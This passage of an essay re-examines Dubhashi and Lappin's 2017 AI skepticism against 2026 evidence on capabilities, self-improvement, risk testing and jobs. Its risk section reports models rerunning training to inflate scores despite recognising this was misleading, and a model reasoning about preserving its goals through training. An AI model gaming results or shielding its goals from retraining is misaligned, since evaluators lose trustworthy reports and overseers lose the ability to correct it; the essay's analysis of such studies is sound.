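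Computer security is another example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company with a security team would be a harder target. Still, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

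As in the training method, a program can check both achievements by testing whether a proof is valid or an attack has worked. Models do worse on tasks that are harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they graded the newest models' work as borderline, up from clearly below the bar a year earlier. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

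The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models met 65 percent of those standards on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, and none did the work as well as Epoch requires of an employee.

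The systems of 2026 are therefore not "narrow", and the claim that they can't do complex reasoning is false, but their abilities are very uneven. Bundy's view of intelligence as many-dimensional fits a system that can solve a Millennium problem but can't plan a research project to Epoch's standard, though we can't predict from it which dimensions will stay weak.

### Self-improvement

Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that deep-learning algorithms do not work in a loop of recursive self-improvement, which was true in 2017. Google researchers had recently used one neural network to design others, but the new networks did not go on to produce better designers.

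AI now does much of the programming in AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading laboratories "now code entirely through AI systems". Clark has a stake in the subject, but outside evaluators have also looked for an effect on the pace of progress. Between August and October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent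 of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the models would have improved only 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

The estimate is shaky. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

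A small experiment suggests that better models speed up researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. That is a 1.8-times speed-up, though on a single task with an easily measured result.

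The models did poorly when tested on replacing a researcher rather than helping one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, so Epoch adjusted the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably read the human paper in training still failed to match the human method.

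Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result using a different method. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about these case studies on the AI as Normal Technology blog, the team objects that most evidence for self-improvement comes from tasks where success is easy to verify, while research can be much messier.

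Two case studies and one invention are a small sample, and Owen and Bye themselves expect rapid progress, but this evidence does show that the loop still needed people in the autumn of 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's estimate puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require the speed-up itself to keep growing, because a laboratory that works steadily at twice its former pace isn't in a runaway loop, and one year of data can't show whether the speed-up will grow.

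Dubhashi and Lappin's sentence would need qualifying to be true today. AI systems now help people build better AI systems, and this partial loop may already have doubled one company's pace.

### Exponential growth or spurts

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then sets AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their results. In simplified form, if a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

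1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has even odds on tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't work for two hours itself, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In the table below, the value for GPT-5 comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The next two values come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

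| Model | METR's result appeared | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about four times in fifteen months. Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

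That looks exponential in a fairly meaningful sense, but critics have several objections, one of which concerns the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive than it looks. It affects the recent part less, because all the horizons in the table are above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

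The human times are uncertain too. METR often has few successful attempts to average, and for some tasks it relies on estimates. Cotra warns that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

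The most important objection for this dispute is that METR's original tasks are tidy, meaning that they are self-contained and a program can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Naam is criticizing other people's projections from METR's data, which are made partly through a separate index, and not METR's measurements themselves. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of index alone. METR has begun to add messier and much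 longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The other half of the claim, that progress comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts, has held up well. OpenAI published the average prediction penalty, the −log p of next-word training, for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A smooth curve drawn through the data up to 2025 would not have predicted this acceleration. Dubhashi and Lappin were wrong to expect spurts instead of exponential growth, since the record has both, but they were right that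 nobody would anticipate the spurts, which have mostly come earlier than people expected.

### Assessing the risk

In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin thought AI was too immature for anyone to assess its risks credibly or respond to them meaningfully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they praised, had listed ways systems might go wrong, but no model could help someone attack a power grid, so no developer had a standard test for that ability.

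Companies now set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and outside evaluators test models or review the companies' conclusions. OpenAI rates both of the models that beat the UK institute's network "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute says its result supports that rating. One section of Anthropic's risk report covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

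That disagreement illustrates the limits of testing. METR had unusual access and still could not say for certain which side of the line the models were on. A test can show that a model is able to do something in a particular setting, but not how often it would do it outside the test, or whether a model that failed would succeed with better tools and more time. A behaviour that appears once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a few hundred trials.

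Dubhashi and Lappin's contrast with climate change therefore still holds in one respect. Climate scientists can give a range for the warming that a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody can give a comparable range for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Dubhashi and Lappin's conclusion that nobody could formulate a meaningful response no longer holds, because an evaluator can find that a model can break into a company network, or recommend precautions, without knowing the chance of catastrophe.

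They also wrote that much or all of the case for existential risk rested on mere logical possibility. Two observations from 2026 go slightly beyond that. The first comes from Epoch's experiment. When the two models could not improve on the existing method, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their written reasoning shows that both recognized this would falsely inflate their results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Brooks had argued that a dangerous program could not exist, because any program clever enough to be dangerous would understand the trouble it was causing. The two models apparently understood what was wrong with their conduct and went ahead anyway. Owen and Bye caution that they can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

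The second concerns a model's own training. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Instrumental convergence would lead the paper-clip machine to preserve its goals too, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. The evidence is thin, because the behaviour was rare, the goals were apparently benign, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its actions. The report provides an observation from a real system for one step of the paper-clip argument, but it describes nothing like a machine seizing resources and adds no evidence for the other steps.

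### What the skeptics can still say

Nobody had publicly demonstrated a superintelligence by December 2026. Superintelligence means far surpassing people in virtually every cognitive domain, and a system that can't do office work to Epoch's standard doesn't meet that definition, even if it excels at mathematics. Dubhashi and Lappin never said how long "the foreseeable future" was, so their claim has nearly been proved right if they meant ten years, but it is too early to judge if they meant thirty.

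Lappin has kept to his view. His book *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in June 2025, again separates imagined dangers from real ones. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Shalom Lappin to release new book on understanding artificial intelligence*, he thinks anxiety about superintelligent agents is out of proportion to what current and likely near-future systems can do. His list of real dangers has grown since 2017, when it consisted mainly of lost jobs and the resulting inequality. Taylor & Francis' *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals* reports that he now also wants international regulation of the large technology companies and reform of intellectual property law. Two months after the book came out, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, an early and hard test of his judgment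 about the near future.

A newer kind of skepticism depends much less on AI staying weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Despite such delays, they still want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, but see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

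This is a better position than the one Dubhashi and Lappin took in 2017, because a surprising new model does not refute it. But it is more convincing about benefits than about harms. A hospital has to wait for a regulator to approve a drug, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's network without anyone's approval. Bostrom's machine would likewise be dangerous because it would not need an organization to adopt it. Whether slow institutions would hold back such a machine depends on how capable it is, so the argument still requires the forecast about capability that Kapoor and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

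## The claims about jobs, checked against the record to 2026

In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin thought AI was already destroying jobs, so the nine years of employment data since then are a reasonable test of this part of their article.

### Where the 50 percent came from

Dubhashi and Lappin named no source for their figure of up to 50 percent, but that June Dubhashi cited *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. The paper estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation.

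Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, explain how they got it. They asked machine-learning experts whether computers could do the tasks that make up 70 occupations, given the best equipment and enough data. The answers became training examples for a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories. It learned how the experts' answers related to features that all occupations share, such as how often workers negotiate or look after customers. It then scored another 632 occupations, giving each a probability p that a machine could do the job. Frey and Osborne counted a score above 0.7 as high risk:

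share at high risk = workers in occupations with p > 0.7 ÷ all workers

The calculation leaves out what the machines will cost, when employers will buy them and what new jobs will appear. It measures exposure to automation, and 47 percent exposure could coincide with no unemployment at all. Osborne and Frey say that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no timeline. The claim about the timeline is not quite right, because the 2013 paper did mention a "decade or two". Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin (2025) quote that phrase and point out that the United States had 17 million more jobs ten years later.

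The case of waiters shows that exposure to automation need not lead to job loss. The experts had called their work safe, but the classifier rated it as automatable. Osborne and Frey say the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the classifier right, but Eatsa had closed most of its restaurants by the time they wrote this.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised a different objection, that even high-risk occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people in the same occupation do different things. Allowing for this, they found that 9 percent of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria. Osborne and Frey replied, fairly, that this model also used workers' sex, education and income, so that a woman with a doctorate who drives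 a taxi would seem harder to replace than a man who has driven one for decades. Osborne and Frey also discuss a later OECD study, which put 14 percent of jobs above a 70 percent risk and another 32 percent between 50 and 70 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, that study would give a total of 46 percent, so part of the disagreement is about which threshold to use.

Dubhashi and Lappin used an estimate of what machines could do to warn about the jobs they might eliminate. This is close to the mistake they found in Bostrom and Häggström, of treating a possibility as a likelihood.

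Dubhashi and Lappin did better on which workers were exposed. Frey and Osborne had observed that exposed jobs tended to need less education, and their classifier gave lawyers a score below 4 percent. Dubhashi and Lappin named accountants and medical and legal consultants as under threat, and large language models have since proved most useful for office work like this. In June Dubhashi explained why such work was vulnerable. People rely on knowledge they can't put into words, which had seemed to protect their jobs because nobody could write the rules for a computer. Machine learning learns from examples, so it doesn't need the rules. Frey and Osborne had thought creative work safe for decades because nobody could state our creative values clearly enough to program them, and learning from examples got around that too. They were right about one educated profession, however, writing that software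 engineering "may soon largely be computerisable".

### What has happened to employment

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on white-collar jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the two groups compared actual employment with the growth trend from 2005 to 2019. If that trend had continued, the United States would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It had about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

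They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The end of the boom is a weak explanation for the whole shortfall, because it should have returned employment to the old trend, not far below it, though that trend may itself have ended. An earlier summary by the same institute, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), dates the losses in the main white-collar industries from late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely come out, so AI can hardly have started them. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the organization began with more than $500 million for training and similar programs, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

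A Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), has better data on who is missing out. Erik Brynjolfsson's book with Andrew McAfee had helped to persuade Dubhashi and Lappin. The study uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups.

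They find no widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

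Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some way other than exposure. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
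| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The effect of education is hard to interpret. Young graduates may be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, or education may matter because AI is good at what colleges teach. The authors call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

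Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbot use had no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and legal professionals, and linked the answers to official records. They then compared changes in earnings and hours after ChatGPT's release between chatbot users and similar people who didn't use chatbots. The average difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2 percent. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

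Young Danes in exposed occupations lost ground, as young Americans did. But firms that encouraged the use of chatbots did not cut back on young workers more than other firms did. This is the best evidence that something other than AI is responsible, but the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work. Comparing firms also misses anything that affects all of them, such as a general reluctance to train beginners whom AI might soon replace.

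To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers would ideally follow a large employer that gave AI to some of its offices, chosen at random, and count whom every office hired over several years. Without such an experiment, they can look for patterns that the other explanations don't predict. If interest rates caused the losses, hiring should recover when rates fall, whereas losses caused by AI should grow as the models improve and be worst where people hand whole tasks to AI. Consistent with this last prediction, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, and was flat or rising where it mostly assists. I think this makes some effect on young workers likely, though I don't consider either study decisive.

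Even if AI caused the entire white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is about 1 percent of American employment. The 50 percent forecast may still come true, because it allowed a few decades and the machines of 2026 can do much more than those of 2017. So far, though, Brooks, who called a similar forecast ludicrous, has been more accurate.

### Working with the machines

Dubhashi and Lappin's first example of a useful partnership between people and machines was computer-assisted chess, where they claimed that teams of people and computers were the strongest players. This was plausible in 2005, when two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person can add almost nothing. In correspondence chess, where players may consult a program for days before each move, nearly every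 top-level game now ends in a draw.

The second example was IBM's Watson, which was supposed to make doctors better at diagnosing and treating disease. In the same month the article appeared, Forbes reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, without ever using it on patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

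Later AI has done better in medicine, but pairing it with a doctor does not always improve the results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could consult GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Somebody had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors.

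Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. If so, partnerships should become less useful as AI improves, as they did in chess.

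The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden is one of the best examples of a successful partnership between people and AI. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44 percent less reading to do. That is good for patients, but a hospital could use the lighter workload to employ fewer radiologists, so Dubhashi and Lappin were right to doubt that partnership alone would protect jobs.

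### Harms the article left out

Unemployment and inequality are the only present dangers in the article, though Dubhashi added accidents with self-driving cars in June. Neither the article nor his June text discusses discrimination, surveillance, deception or cyberattack. Some of these dangers were already well known. In 2016 ProPublica had reported that a program used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants.

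In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed, and then posted the results. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. This kind of harm requires neither job losses nor superintelligence. Such cases support Dubhashi and Lappin's view that existing AI deserves attention, but they count against singling out employment as the danger.

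### If no task is immune

In June 2017 Dubhashi went further than the article had. He distinguished the technological singularity from an "economic singularity", in which AI matches people at so many specific tasks that a large share of jobs disappears, perhaps eventually all of them. His main evidence was that DeepMind's programs had learned Atari games and Go without anyone programming a strategy. He concluded that "no task will be immune to automation", although in February he and Lappin had called the same technology thoroughly primitive for more complex tasks.

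The new claim also weakens his case for skepticism about superintelligence. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and choosing which question to study. If no task is immune to automation, machines will eventually do all of these, and they could then build better machines, which is how I. J. Good's argument begins. The rest of that argument doesn't follow automatically, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. But the article cited the lack of a self-improvement loop as a reason for doubt, and Dubhashi's new claim implies that this lack is temporary.

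Dubhashi's best reply is that he defined the economic singularity in terms of specific tasks and the technological singularity in terms of general intelligence, and automating tasks one by one does not produce general intelligence. Bundy had pointed out that a collection of narrow programs still can't combine its abilities as a person does. The distinction was sensible in 2017, when engineers built a separate system for each task.

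The reply is weaker now, because developers have mostly stopped automating tasks one by one, and a single language model can write code, draft contracts and prove theorems. Even without that change, the reply has a problem, because a self-improvement loop only requires machines that are good at AI research, and a collection of specialized programs could in principle be enough.

Dubhashi could say instead that AI research will be among the last tasks to be automated, long after accounting. The tests in which AI agents failed to match human researchers give this some support, although programming, a large part of the job, was one of the first tasks that AI took over. This reply would let him keep the February forecast, since half of all jobs could disappear while people still did the research. It would not help with the June claim, because machines that can do every task in the economy can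 also do AI research.
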